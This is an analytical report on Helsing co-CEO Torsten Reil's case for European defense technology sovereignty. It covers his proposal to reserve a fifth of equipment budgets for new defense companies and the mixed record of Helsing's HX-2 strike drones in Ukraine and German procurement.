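# Torsten Reil on European technological sovereignty and defense autonomy

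## Who Torsten Reil is and what he argues

Torsten Reil is a technology entrepreneur and the co-chief executive of Helsing, a Munich company that makes artificial intelligence (AI), drones and aircraft for armed forces. In interviews and at conferences, he argues that European states must build and control their own military AI, and the weapons that carry it, instead of relying on the United States, and that they have only a few years to start. He has a financial interest in the argument, since Helsing sells much of what he says Europe should buy.

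Technological sovereignty means the ability to develop, produce, change and use a technology without another state's permission or supplies. Defense autonomy is the wider aim of European states being able to defend themselves without depending on American forces or weapons. A German factory that makes German-designed drones adds to sovereignty, but it adds less to autonomy if the army still needs American satellites to find the targets.

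### From computer games to weapons

Reil worked in computer animation before he moved into defense. He left a biology doctorate at Oxford in 2001 to found NaturalMotion, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies. The firm began by using a neural network to control the movements of simulated creatures, sold the technology to film studios and the makers of the Grand Theft Auto games, and then took a large risk by making its own phone games. This account of the firm's work comes from Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), a machine-written summary of a podcast interview he gave that December. Zynga, an American games company, bought NaturalMotion for $527 million in 2014.

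Reil founded Helsing in March 2021 with Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler. Scherf, the other co-chief executive, is a former McKinsey partner who had spent two years as a special adviser in the German defense ministry. Köhler, the president, had worked on medical AI at a Munich research centre. The three often speak on the same themes, and Scherf sometimes goes further than Reil.

Reil traces the company to two events. The first was Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and what he called the "lack of reaction by European and Western governments in general", in remarks that Contrary Research quotes. The second was the 2018 protests by Google employees against their company's work for the Pentagon, which Reil could not understand. He thought open societies needed protecting and wondered who would do the work if Google's best engineers would not. According to Recall, the founders also expected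 Russia to invade Ukraine and China to invade Taiwan when they started the company. Russia invaded eleven months after they started, but Reil told that story in 2024, so it is a recollection rather than a recorded forecast.

### How European states buy, and what they buy from America

Procurement is how a government specifies, orders and pays for military equipment. Traditionally, a ministry specifies what it wants and hires a prime contractor, a large established company such as Airbus or Saab that holds the main contract and manages the suppliers. A new defense company, or new entrant, is a recently founded and usually venture-funded firm that sells weapons or military software. *Investoren pumpen 1,8 Milliarden US-Dollar in Helsing* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Helsing now prefers the label "neo prime", meaning a young, software-centred firm that competes with the established ones.

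Established and venture-funded firms pay for development differently. *How Helsing Sees the World* (Resilience Media, 2025) reports that Helsing's team drew this comparison at the company's first press day, in July 2025. The team said that established firms wait for a government requirement and put about 3% into research and development, while venture-funded firms put in 30% to 40% before any contract exists. The comparison slightly favors Helsing, because any young company with few sales will show a high percentage if spending is measured against revenue. Still, the two kinds of firm do differ in who carries the risk, since investors rather than the ministry lose the money if a venture-funded product fails.

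European forces rely most on American suppliers for equipment that Europe doesn't make or makes too slowly. American exports of major arms to Europe rose by 217% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Global arms flows jump nearly 10 per cent as European demand soars* (2026). Defense News (2026) reported that the United States supplied 58% of the major arms that European NATO members imported in 2021–25, down from 64% in 2020–24. These percentages exclude what European armies buy from their own industries. A SIPRI researcher quoted in IntelliNews' *European arms imports triple as global transfers rise, SIPRI says* singled out imports of combat aircraft and long-range air defense, neither of which a buyer can replace quickly.

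Some of the dependence is missing from arms statistics. The Insider lists satellite navigation, Starlink communications, satellite intelligence, transport aircraft and refuelling tankers, and software is another example. NATO bought its battlefield AI system from the American company Palantir in about six months, and Pierre Vandier, the admiral who leads the alliance's modernisation, said there was "no real competitor" able to deliver as fast, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. By November, European defense ministries were looking for alternatives, Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*.

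Relying on a foreign supplier for defense products is dangerous because the supplier can withhold them. Tolksdorf (2026), in *The risks of Europe's reliance on U.S. defense products*, warns of limits on American production, a change in who gets deliveries first, and the chance that the Trump administration will use arms exports as leverage over its allies.

### The argument in five steps

Reil has not published the case as a single document. His statements between December 2024 and early 2026 fit together as follows.

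1. Russia is arming for more than the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 Reil put Russian output at about 1,500 new or refurbished tanks a year, most of them bound for storage, and said "we have to assume that he intends to use them somehow", meaning Vladimir Putin, and probably outside Ukraine. In October 2025 he pointed to incursions into Polish and Estonian airspace, as Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025) reported. Stored tanks would also fit an army that is replacing its losses. But Reil is making an argument about prudence, and for that the hostile reading only has to be plausible. The title of a Financial Times interview with him, listed in the notes to Financial Times' *Future weapons* (2025), has the same emphasis: "We have to be prepared".

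2. Europe cannot count on American protection indefinitely. In December 2024, by Recall's summary, Reil said that both the ability and the willingness of partners, the United States included, might decline over time. He expected European defense spending to keep rising whatever the incoming Trump administration did. A year later President Trump threatened to seize Greenland, the autonomous territory of a NATO ally, and then backed down. Even so, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, warned in the same month that Europe could not defend itself without the United States, according to AFP's *'Keep dreaming': NATO chief says Europe can't defend itself without US* (2026). Rutte was describing the present and Reil the long run, so both can be right.

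3. Military power is moving from hardware to software and autonomy. At the July 2025 press day Reil and Scherf described "inverting the capability triangle". Armies used to buy a complex aircraft or vehicle with some software to support it; now the sensors and the software do most of the work, and the machine can be simple. Reil's comparison in December 2024 was with Tesla: arms makers that misjudge the change could go the way of carmakers that misjudged electric, software-heavy cars. Ukraine is good evidence that cheap drones matter. It is weaker evidence that they replace the combat aircraft and long-range air defenses that Europeans still import.

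4. Europe could not make up a delay of five to seven years. Building the right teams in Europe "costs a couple of billion now", Reil said in July 2025, and anyone who sits out that long "simply cannot catch up anymore".

5. Europe should therefore "develop homegrown systems that we control". Reil said this in October 2025, and he included control over how much autonomy a weapon has. He said of Helsing's planned unmanned fighter, the CA-1 Europa, that it "can be built in Europe and should be built in Europe". In February 2026 he discussed its maiden flight in an interview for which Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) gave 2029 as the date of operational readiness.

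The argument depends most on the claim about lost time, which is also the least supported. In its defense, Köhler said at the same press day that AI research needs computing power and money on a scale that only large private laboratories have, so Europe's scattered small firms look competitive for a couple of years until an American company with 10 to 1,000 times the resources overwhelms them. The Estonian think tank ICDS also argues in *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) that Europe risks trailing in military AI, but trailing doesn't mean being shut out for good. Helsing's chief operating officer, Sam Rogerson, told the same journalists that long experience is not necessarily useful in AI, because current knowledge rests on the last two or three years of innovation. If so, a latecomer with enough money could re-enter the field by hiring the right people. Helsing itself was founded in 2021 and within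 four years had work on the Eurofighter, Europe's main jointly built combat aircraft. The five-to-seven-year limit is better read as an experienced founder's judgement than as a finding.

A government could also accept everything Reil says about Russia and speed but still buy American, since that is often the quickest way to get a working system. NATO did this with Palantir. Only doubt about American commitment makes urgency a reason to buy European. How much delay a government should accept for the sake of control depends on how seriously it takes that doubt, and Reil does not quantify the trade-off.

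In December 2024 Reil said he wanted Europe to become an equal partner that can protect itself. He has not called for Europe to leave NATO or ban American equipment. On stage with him in October 2025, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a managing director at the American investment firm General Catalyst and a member of Helsing's board, said it made sense to rely on American technology for the Patriot air defense system and the F-35 fighter. Those examples were hers, but Resilience Media reported that both speakers accepted supplies from allies where Europe cannot manage alone. Scherf took a harder line, telling Der Spiegel that on NATO's eastern flank Europeans should be able to act "as far as possible, purely European", as translated in osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Urges European‑Only NATO East Flank, Demands Faster EU Defense Procurement*. Reil expects the prime contractors to keep a role, even though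 he wants governments to reserve a fifth of equipment spending for new companies.

### Ambition and capital

Reil thinks Europe's biggest problem is a lack of ambition, not of capital. The page for 20VC's podcast episode *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024) lists this claim among its topics, along with his view that people make too much of where a company is founded.

Reil said in October 2025 that European venture funds "didn't want to touch defence" when Helsing started, but that almost all of them now do. Fürstenberg confirmed that rules attached to her fund's public backing had kept her out of Helsing's first round. Also in October, Reil told a London conference that the sector was in a bubble and that "80% of these companies probably won't make it", according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025). A bubble means that investors are offering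 more money than the good companies can absorb, which is what one would expect if the sector were not short of capital.

Resilience Media reported that investors at a London conference in October 2026 agreed that Europe lacks late-stage capital and governments willing to take risks. Helsing's American rival Anduril raised $5 billion in May 2026, nearly three times what Helsing raised two months later. Reil may be right about why few Europeans try to build such a company, but those who do still get money on that scale largely from America, as Helsing did.

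### How European is Helsing?

Reil thinks founders are partly responsible for sovereignty because they choose their investors. He said in July 2025 that Helsing had made itself a sovereign European company by raising its first round from Europeans and then bringing more of them into later rounds. As a result, he said, EU investors still owned 80% of it. He also said that "we are not looking to ever sell this company to someone else".

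Helsing's funding record is more mixed. After a first round of €8.5 million, the company raised €100 million from Prima Materia, the investment firm of Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek. General Catalyst led the €450 million round in 2024, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing further strengthens European defence capabilities with funding round*. Prima Materia led again in 2025, when Helsing raised €600 million at a reported valuation of €12 billion.

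In July 2026, Helsing (2026) announced that it had raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion. It named ten participants: Dragoneer, Lightspeed, Disruptive, Iconiq, Goldman Sachs's growth fund, JPMorganChase, the Canada Pension Plan's investment board, General Catalyst, Plural and Stepstone. Only Plural is European. According to Resilience Media, Dragoneer, an American firm, took the largest share, and Prima Materia did not take part. The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* reports that Prima Materia invested again, but Helsing's statement lists it as an existing investor, not as a participant.

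Nobody has confirmed the 80% figure since the round closed. In May 2026, when a smaller round was under discussion, SiliconANGLE (2026) cited an unnamed source as saying that Helsing would remain almost 80% European-owned. The Next Web later attributed the figure to Reil. In July the company described itself only as "predominantly European-owned". If Europeans held 80% before the round and sold no existing shares, non-Europeans bought all the new shares, and the $18 billion valuation includes the new money, then the new investors own 1.8/18, or 10%, and the European share drops to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. So 80% is probably now somewhat too high, but the claim of a European majority looks safe unless Europeans also sold many of their existing shares.

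Shareholders' nationality is an imprecise test of sovereignty. A minority stake held in New York does not give the US government a veto over a drone made in Bavaria, but an American component subject to US export rules might. Fürstenberg raised a similar problem with European drone makers' dependence on Chinese parts.

A stock-market listing would further loosen the tie between Helsing's ownership and Europe, because buyers anywhere could acquire the shares. Reil said in July 2025 that no listing was planned, but he named public markets as one way for Helsing to stay independent. The company has since adopted a European corporate form that companies often take before listing. After a listing, European ownership could fall below 80% without Reil breaking his promise not to sell Helsing to another company.

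## The proposal to reserve a fifth of equipment spending for new companies

On the 20VC podcast in December 2024, Reil proposed requiring governments to spend 20% of their equipment budgets with new defense companies. He said the share was then below 1%. Equipment spending is the part of a defense budget that buys weapons and other equipment, rather than covering pay, pensions and upkeep. Recall's summary of the interview and a second machine-written summary agree on both numbers, but they paraphrase him, so his wording may have been more qualified. Neither defines a new company, though the rule's effect would depend heavily on that definition.

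Reil blamed new companies' low share mainly on incentives. Officials may lose their jobs if they take a chance on a young company and the product is poor, but not if they bought it from a prime contractor, as everyone does. So they stick with long-standing suppliers, although Reil said that some people in procurement agencies and politics sincerely want to innovate. In his view, the primes deliver slowly and have little reason to pay for research themselves. Under a mandatory share, officials would also have to explain why they bought nothing from new companies.

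Reil conceded that many procurement rules exist for good reasons, but he complained that officials apply them too slowly or in the wrong cases. He gave the example of single-use drones, which governments struggle to buy because they are single-use. He also wanted a wider reform to make buying faster. A quota is appealing because a parliament could write it into the next budget without waiting for that reform. But the old procedures would stay in place, and a new company could still spend years on paperwork before receiving any of the money.

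### A fifth of the German budget

Germany's budget for 2027 gives an idea of the sums. The government's draft put the defense ministry's budget at €109.7 billion, of which €55.8 billion was for military procurement, according to Großwald's *Klingbeil's 2027 Budget* (2026). The budget committee kept the total and moved money around within it, as Deutscher Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026) records, and parliament passed the budget on 27 November, taz's *Höchststand bei Verteidigungsausgaben* (2026) reported. The final procurement figure may therefore differ a little from the draft. On the draft figure:

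- 1% is €0.56 billion
- 10% is €5.58 billion
- 20% is €11.16 billion

Actual equipment spending is probably higher. *Neuer Wehretat* (Linnemann, 2026) puts German defense spending for 2027 at about €139.65 billion, and most of the extra €30 billion presumably comes from the special fund that Germany created in 2022 to re-equip its forces. If the full €30 billion also bought equipment, a fifth of equipment spending would be about €17 billion.

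Even €11 billion is a lot of money for this sector. Semafor's *German defense tech co-CEO warns of ‘bubble’* (2025) reported late that year that the data company Dealroom expected European defense start-ups to raise $2.3 billion in venture capital in 2025. The German quota alone would be more than five times that amount every year. The German antimilitarist institute IMI put the strike-drone orders planned for Helsing and its rival Stark in February 2026 at a combined €4.3 billion, which would fill less than two-fifths of one year's quota even if the ministry paid it all at once. Reil himself said on the podcast that few defense start-ups had reached any scale. A jump from 1% to 20% in one budget would leave the ministry with more money than good products to spend it on, so a workable quota would have to rise in steps.

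### How closed is the market?

The most useful check on Reil's diagnosis is *Reforming European defence procurement to boost military innovation and startups* (2026), a policy brief from Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. It uses the Kiel Military Procurement Tracker, a dataset of military orders that Guntram Wolff and colleagues compiled at the Kiel Institute. Bruegel added up the orders that Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom placed between 2020 and 2025, in 2024 prices, credited each order to its main company, and ranked the companies. For the United States, it used federal government contract data.

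Bruegel reports that the ten largest contractors received between 67% and 90% of the total in the three European countries and under 40% in the United States. The totals in its tables give somewhat lower European figures:

| Country | Orders, 2020–25 | Share of the ten largest contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €256.3 billion | 66% |
| United Kingdom | €83.3 billion | 77% |
| Poland | €72.6 billion | 84% |
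| United States | $2,970 billion | 36% |

These shares are weaker evidence for Reil than they look. The largest German contractor on the list, with €34.1 billion, is Bw Bekleidungsmanagement, a state-owned company that supplies the army's clothing. BWI, which Shephard's *Germany spends big on digitalisation and guided munitions* describes as an in-house company of the defense ministry, runs IT services, and HIL maintains army vehicles. Together the three account for 26% of German orders, but buying uniforms from a state-owned supplier doesn't show that the government prefers Rheinmetall to a drone start-up. The American market is also many times larger, so one would expect ten firms to cover less of it, and Bruegel warns that the comparison is difficult. Most importantly, money that goes outside the top ten can still go to other old companies.

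Bruegel's count of start-ups is more direct evidence. It found only two among the contractors of all three European countries through 2024. Britain paid £17 million in 2023 to explore the use of Anduril's command software, and Germany ordered four armored vehicles from the Dutch firm Defenture in 2021. The Anduril contract was about 0.03% of the value of Britain's orders from 2020 to 2024. The tracker names only the main contractor, so it can miss start-ups that work as subcontractors, as Helsing did with Saab on the Eurofighter. Still, Reil's figure of "less than 1%" was very likely right.

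The situation he described was also about to change. According to Bruegel, Helsing, Stark and the drone maker Quantum Systems all received significant German orders in 2025. That October, Resilience Media reported, Reil said there was "a sense of urgency" about speeding up procurement that had been missing a year before, and that bigger budgets were leaving more money for technologies that work in Ukraine. Faster buying somewhat weakens the case for a quota, which was partly meant to force a change that the Russian threat has since begun to bring about, although a ministry can also buy faster from its existing suppliers.

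Bruegel gives another reason for the old pattern, apart from people's fear for their jobs. A contract with a small company takes about as much work to set up as one with a large company, which delivers more. As an example of how slowly the system can move, the brief notes that sixteen years after the German navy commissioned its first K130 corvette, it has five of these warships and cannot fly drones from any of them. A quota would not obviously have helped. Bruegel would rather give ships' captains small budgets and let them order directly from an online marketplace, as Ukrainian units have been able to do since April 2025.

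It also recommends involving new firms early, paying several companies to develop each new technology, and including several suppliers in each framework contract, under which the buyer places orders as needs arise. It comes close to Reil's proposal when it asks national parliaments to consider mandatory minimum levels of procurement from small and medium-sized companies, arguing that ministries and procurement agencies have no incentive to make the change themselves.

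Reil's proposal only partly overlaps with Bruegel's, because his is for new companies and Bruegel's is for small and medium-sized ones. The European Union usually defines a medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 employees. Helsing, which Reil co-founded, had around 350 when he appeared on the podcast, so Bruegel's minimum would probably have excluded it.

### What happened to reserved money in the United States

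The United States has long reserved some defense money for small businesses. By law, federal agencies with large research budgets must set aside a small percentage for such firms, and the Pentagon is the biggest user of the scheme. For most of the scheme's history, officials chose the topics and small firms applied to research them. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms propose their own technology.

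Economists led by Sabrina Howell compared open competitions with conventional awards. According to Bruegel's summary, firms that won open competitions went on to sell more to the Pentagon, file more patents and raise more venture capital, while conventional awards had no significant effect on sales to the Pentagon. This is the most informative evidence available on Reil's idea, and it is mixed. Reserved money can turn small firms into real suppliers, but for decades officials spent it in a way that apparently did not. A European quota could easily fail for the same reason if ministries kept writing the same narrow specifications. The study also measured only sales, patents and investment, which can all rise without a firm making better weapons.

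Framework contracts show a similar pattern. After small businesses entered multi-supplier contracts, their sales to the Pentagon grew by 456% relative to small firms on other kinds of contract, compared with 168% for those in single-supplier contracts. Bruegel cautions that this is a correlation and that stronger firms may have got into the better contracts. Anduril, founded in 2017, won small-business research awards in 2019 and joined a large framework contract in 2020. By 2025 its sales to the Pentagon had reached $300 million.

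Small businesses of any age increased their share of Pentagon procurement from 17% to about 20% after a 2013 reform. Reil wants new companies alone to receive 20% of Europe's equipment spending.

### New companies or new technologies?

European governments have begun to change their procurement rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes "material changes" to procedures that used to be inflexible and favored large incumbents. But the best-known reforms differ from Reil's proposal.

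The British government announced in March 2025 that at least 10% of its equipment budget would go to novel technologies such as drones and AI. That October, Helsing board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg said that Sweden had reserved part of its budget, without saying how much, for modern defense technologies and that Greece was considering something similar, according to Resilience Media. The British and Swedish rules, as described, reserve money for a type of product, so established companies such as BAE Systems and Saab can compete for it by selling drones. Reil's rule would exclude those companies from the reserved fifth, but would in principle let a new company use it to sell conventional equipment such as trucks.

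Which rule is better depends on how well the primes can adapt. If they are as slow as Reil thinks, they will lose most of the competitions for novel technologies, and the money will go to new companies without a quota. If they can adapt, a quota based on company age would exclude capable bidders for no military gain. Reil could answer that officials would still give the drone contract to the supplier they know, however good the newcomer's drone was. The Bruegel data up to 2024 make that a reasonable worry. A compromise would be to reserve money for new technologies and require open competitions with at least one new company among the finalists.

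Germany has concentrated on speeding up procurement. An acceleration law, which the cabinet approved as a draft in July 2025, simplifies contract awards and makes it easier to pay suppliers in advance, which helps young firms with little cash. It doesn't reserve a share of equipment spending for them. It also loosens the normal duty to split large contracts into smaller lots, which exists partly to give smaller bidders a chance, so the faster procedure may be less open to them.

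France has reported the clearest shift toward smaller firms without a quota like Reil's. Its defense ministry created an innovation agency and simplified purchasing. The ministry says that small and mid-sized firms received 25% of defense spending in 2024, up from 14% in 2022, though many of them are presumably older companies.

None of this addresses a complaint Scherf made in a February 2026 interview with Der Spiegel. He called it absurd that American products are often easier to buy than European ones and wanted the EU's procurement rules changed as soon as possible, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands a Fully European Defense for NATO's Eastern Flank*. Scherf had spent two years in the German defense ministry working to make procurement more efficient. American products are often easier to buy partly because EU law exempts contracts between governments from competitive tendering,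 and the US government often sells American weapons through such contracts. A European company selling directly to a ministry has no equivalent exemption.

Reil's quota would not remove that advantage. Unless the definition of a new company included a European test, the quota would give American suppliers another way into the market, since Anduril was one of only two start-ups Bruegel found. This gap is surprising in a proposal that is part of an argument about sovereignty. A rule on where a company develops its products and who controls them would easily close it, but would also raise questions about Helsing's American investors.

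### Objections

Reil would profit from the rule. He proposed it within days of announcing the HX-2, Helsing's strike drone, and few other European start-ups were large enough to take big orders. If Helsing won a quarter of the German quota, it would receive €2.8 billion a year. The company has been on the German parliament's lobby register since August 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Reil's interest does not make his diagnosis wrong, and Bruegel, which does not sell drones, reached a similar one. But it is a good reason not to let the industry write the details of the rule. For example, a rule that counted companies as new for ten years would cover Helsing until 2031, by which time it may effectively be a prime contractor.

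A quota may also lead ministries to buy weak products. Officials who have to spend a fixed sum by December will take what is on offer, and suppliers who know this have less reason to improve. This seems the most serious objection, because Reil himself thinks guaranteed orders made the primes complacent. The obvious reply is to reserve the money for new companies as a group and make them compete for it. Britain is doing something like this with Project Nightfall, in which three industry teams are developing a ballistic missile for Ukraine. Ministries could also carry unspent money over to the next year instead of buying something mediocre. Both safeguards depend on having several good new companies in each field, and most fields do not have them yet.

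Another objection is that new companies don't make some kinds of weapons. Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst at the London institute RUSI, argued in 2025 that NATO should not replace traditional firepower with drones. No start-up will be delivering long-range air defense batteries in the next few years. Reil would presumably answer that four-fifths of the equipment budget remains for everything else. On the podcast he accepted that much of the new money would have to repair existing gaps. The German defense ministry's budget rises by €27.1 billion in 2027. The quota would take about two-fifths of that increase, so for now it need not cut any existing program.

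The proposal is difficult to carry out because much of any year's equipment budget pays for orders from earlier years. By Bruegel's count, Germany placed orders worth €132 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone, and it will be paying for them for a long time. If half of the €55.8 billion for 2027 is already committed, a quota of €11.2 billion would take 40% of what the ministry is still free to spend. Applying the 20% to new orders instead of total spending would avoid this, but the quota would take effect much more slowly.

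### Helping new companies when most of them will fail

Ten months after proposing the quota, Reil warned of a bubble. "There will be consolidation," he said, according to Bloomberg. Semafor noted that others in the industry were more optimistic and pointed to decades of underinvestment that Europe still had to make up. It seems odd at first to reserve a fifth of all equipment spending for a group of companies when Reil himself estimates that four in five of them will probably disappear.

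The two positions are consistent if the quota is meant to produce a few large companies rather than keep many small ones alive, which seems to be Reil's view. On the podcast he expected the market to stay roughly as it is, dominated by primes and their suppliers, with a limited number of newcomers. He thought most start-ups would get stuck between a promising prototype and a regular military program, because that step requires specialists in compliance, security and government relations, who are in short supply. Köhler's argument about the cost of computing power leads to the same conclusion. Orders would then show which companies can deliver and which have only raised money, and a lack of that information is part of what makes a bubble.

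Consolidation has since begun. Resilience Media reported that a company called Onodrim raised $300 million in November 2026 to buy smaller defense technology firms. A warning about a bubble is convenient for the market leader, though, because it may discourage investors from backing its rivals. According to IMI, companies like Helsing need good relations with governments and long-term purchase guarantees to outlast the start-up boom. A quota would come close to such a guarantee.

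Bruegel, by contrast, wants several suppliers for each product wherever possible, partly to keep prices down and partly because an enemy can destroy a single factory. Köhler's case for scale is strong for training AI models but much weaker for airframes, motors and warheads, where several mid-sized manufacturers can compete. A government could accept one or two European suppliers of the core software and still insist on many makers of the drones that run it. That would suit Helsing less well because it wants to sell both the software and the drones.

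If a start-up closed, an army that had bought from it could also be left with thousands of drones that nobody can improve, a problem Reil's proposal does not address. A software-defined weapon, meaning one with simple hardware whose performance comes mainly from software, quickly loses its value without updates because the enemy keeps changing its jamming. Ministries can protect themselves by demanding access to the source code and the right to have another company maintain it. New companies may resist, since the code is most of what they own.

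## Helsing's strike drones as a test of the new-company model

A quota makes sense only if new companies deliver good weapons once governments buy from them. Helsing's strike drones are the best test of that so far. A strike drone, also called a loitering munition, is a single-use drone that flies to a target and explodes. Ukrainian troops already use Helsing's drones, largely at Germany's expense, and the German armed forces are now buying them too.

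Helsing uses investors' money to develop weapons before any government orders them. This explains the 30% to 40% that it says venture-funded firms spend on research. "We can't wait for government to give us R&D contracts," Reil said at the July 2025 press day, Resilience Media reported. Scherf compared this with the pandemic, when some companies began vaccine research without waiting for the state, according to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*. But governments ordered large numbers of doses before regulators had approved any vaccine, and so carried part of the risk, which weakens the comparison.

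The other half of the model is to keep the hardware simple and do the difficult work in software. Scherf said European arms makers had struggled to raise output even with two or three shifts, because complex parts are hard to make in large numbers. Journalists at the press day saw a drone frame that takes about 45 minutes to assemble, not counting the motors and electronics. Köhler said the program that runs Helsing's AI models on the Eurofighter also runs on a small drone. This reuse should make each weapon cheaper, because many products share the development cost.

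### From the HF-1 to the HX-2

Helsing developed its first drone, the HF-1, in response to a Ukrainian request for a weapon that could strike 40 to 100 kilometres away despite heavy jamming. The Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy supplied the airframe, and Helsing added electronics and AI software. Ukraine ordered 4,000 in 2024. According to Mukherjee (2025) in *Helsing scales up HX-2 strike drones production for Ukraine*, Germany paid for the order and the Ukrainian defense ministry oversaw the contract. Helsing had delivered 1,950 of the drones by July 2025.

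The HX-2 is Helsing's own design. It weighs 12 kilograms, including a four-kilogram payload, and has a range of about 100 kilometres. It navigates by landmarks, comparing its camera's view of the ground with a digital map. Once an operator has approved a target, the drone can steer itself the rest of the way even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Masse und Präzision*, Helsing's December 2024 announcement of the drone, described it as already in production.

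In February 2025, Helsing (2025) announced that it would make 6,000 HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine and that its first factory, in southern Germany, was complete. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an undisclosed international donor was paying. In April, however, Bloomberg found that the German defense ministry had not yet committed to financing the purchase and would do so only if Helsing met certain conditions, according to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*. Fiorenza reported in *Ukraine conflict* that in July Simon Brünjes, who runs Helsing's drone work in Ukraine, expected the HX-2 to qualify for use there within weeks. Helsing says Ukraine has since approved the drone for the front, but there were still problems with front-line testing that autumn.

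Output figures are rough. The factory was making more than 450 HX-2s a month in July 2025, and in January 2026 Helsing spoke of delivering "several hundred drones per month" to Ukraine. In July 2026 Helsing described the HX-2 as combat-proven, with thousands deployed to the front, in a press release carried by sUAS News as *Helsing Expands U.S. Market* (2026). Earlier that month, DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) had quoted Helsing as saying that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their performance. Both statements can be true if most of the drones had not yet been used, but in that case "combat-proven" is a generous description.

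### Performance in Ukraine and in trials

The most damaging report came from Bloomberg in January 2026, based on a German defense ministry presentation from the previous November and five people familiar with the drones. Only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, according to Kyiv Post's account of the report. Both of Helsing's models lacked the parts for three promised AI functions: guidance on the way to the target, guidance in the final approach, and visual target acquisition. About 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's stocks, and the parties were converting the rest of that contract to HX-2s. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that some of Bloomberg's sources also said jamming near the front cut the link to the operator.

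The newspaper Welt then reported, citing a Ukrainian document, that the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases. Militarnyi's article *WELT* lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and awkward touch controls among the causes of the misses, and says Russian air defenses contributed little.

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation, denied that many HX-2s failed at launch, and said the contract had always provided for a switch from the HF-1 to the HX-2. In a statement on the day of Bloomberg's report, Helsing (2026) added that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2 and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. These requests were not funded orders, however, and Bloomberg's sources said Germany would not place another order until Ukraine showed interest. The German ministry said only that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation,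 without confirming or denying its contents. The claim that AI parts were missing is the hardest to assess, because Brünjes had said six months earlier that the HF-1 stays on a target despite jamming once it has locked on.

Later reports are more favorable. In March 2026, DW's reporter watched an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. The motor didn't start on the first attempt, the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station, and the crew aborted the mission when clouds made navigation difficult. On its next mission, the crew hit a truck. The crew's commander said the HX-2 could identify targets by itself, so that function evidently worked by then, though the drone couldn't tell whether a target was already destroyed. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarizes a Ukrainian state media video in which soldiers of another brigade said about 80% of the drones they launched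 hit their targets.

In May 2026, American and British troops tested the HX-2 under jamming at an exercise in Lithuania and hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Helsing reports hit rates close to 100% from military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

With samples this small, five hits in 14 is consistent with a true hit rate of about 16% to 61%, and 15 in 17 with about 66% to 97%, so the difference is probably not luck. It could reflect improvements to the drone, but also the setting, since a training ground is easier than the front. The figures also count different things, and a rate per launched drone leaves out failures at launch, which were the main problem in Bloomberg's report.

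The HF-1 is the best evidence that Helsing's drones improve after delivery. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit DW visited, said the early results were poor but that Helsing responded to feedback, and that the drone had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He is fairly credible because he is apparently the same soldier who had publicly attacked the HF-1's price a year earlier. Improving in response to feedback is how a software-defined weapon is supposed to work, but it also means that Ukrainian crews did some of the testing in combat.

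Helsing's original claim that AI makes the HX-2 resistant to jamming was too broad. Brünjes said in July 2025 that if the link fails before the operator has approved an attack, the drone returns to the last point of contact. Helsing chose this design to keep a person in control, but it lets an enemy stop an attack by jamming the link before the operator approves it.

### The German order

The German armed forces planned to test loitering munitions with combat troops in 2025 and then decide on a larger purchase, according to Janes. They continued despite the reports from Ukraine. Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (January 2026) reported that members of parliament responsible for the defense budget saw no risk to the purchase.

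On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved initial contracts of about €269 million each for Helsing's HX-2 and the Virtus, a larger drone from its Berlin rival Stark. According to DroneXL (2026), the defense ministry had wanted options that could raise Helsing's contract to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion, but the committee removed those ceilings. It capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required a new vote before further spending, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. C4ISRNet (2026) reported instead that options could add €1 billion to each initial contract if the drones proved mature and parliament agreed. The prime contractor Rheinmetall was to get the same spending plan for a third drone.

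The HX-2 passed its live-warhead tests in November 2026. According to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026), the procurement office did not disclose how many shots were fired or how many hit. Stark's drone had passed the same stage in late August. Neither drone has completed qualification, the full set of proofs the armed forces require before using a weapon. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that until then, firm orders cover only the drones needed for testing. The armed forces expect first deliveries for training before the end of 2026 and plan to equip their brigade in Lithuania from 2027.

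If that schedule holds, German soldiers will get their first drones about ten months after the contract. That is quick, and the ministry deserves part of the credit. Its contracts let development, testing and preparation for service overlap, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). But the HX-2 still has not qualified for German service, two years after Helsing described it as in production. The case also doesn't show that a prime contractor would have been slower. Rheinmetall's drone will qualify later because the ministry bought it later.

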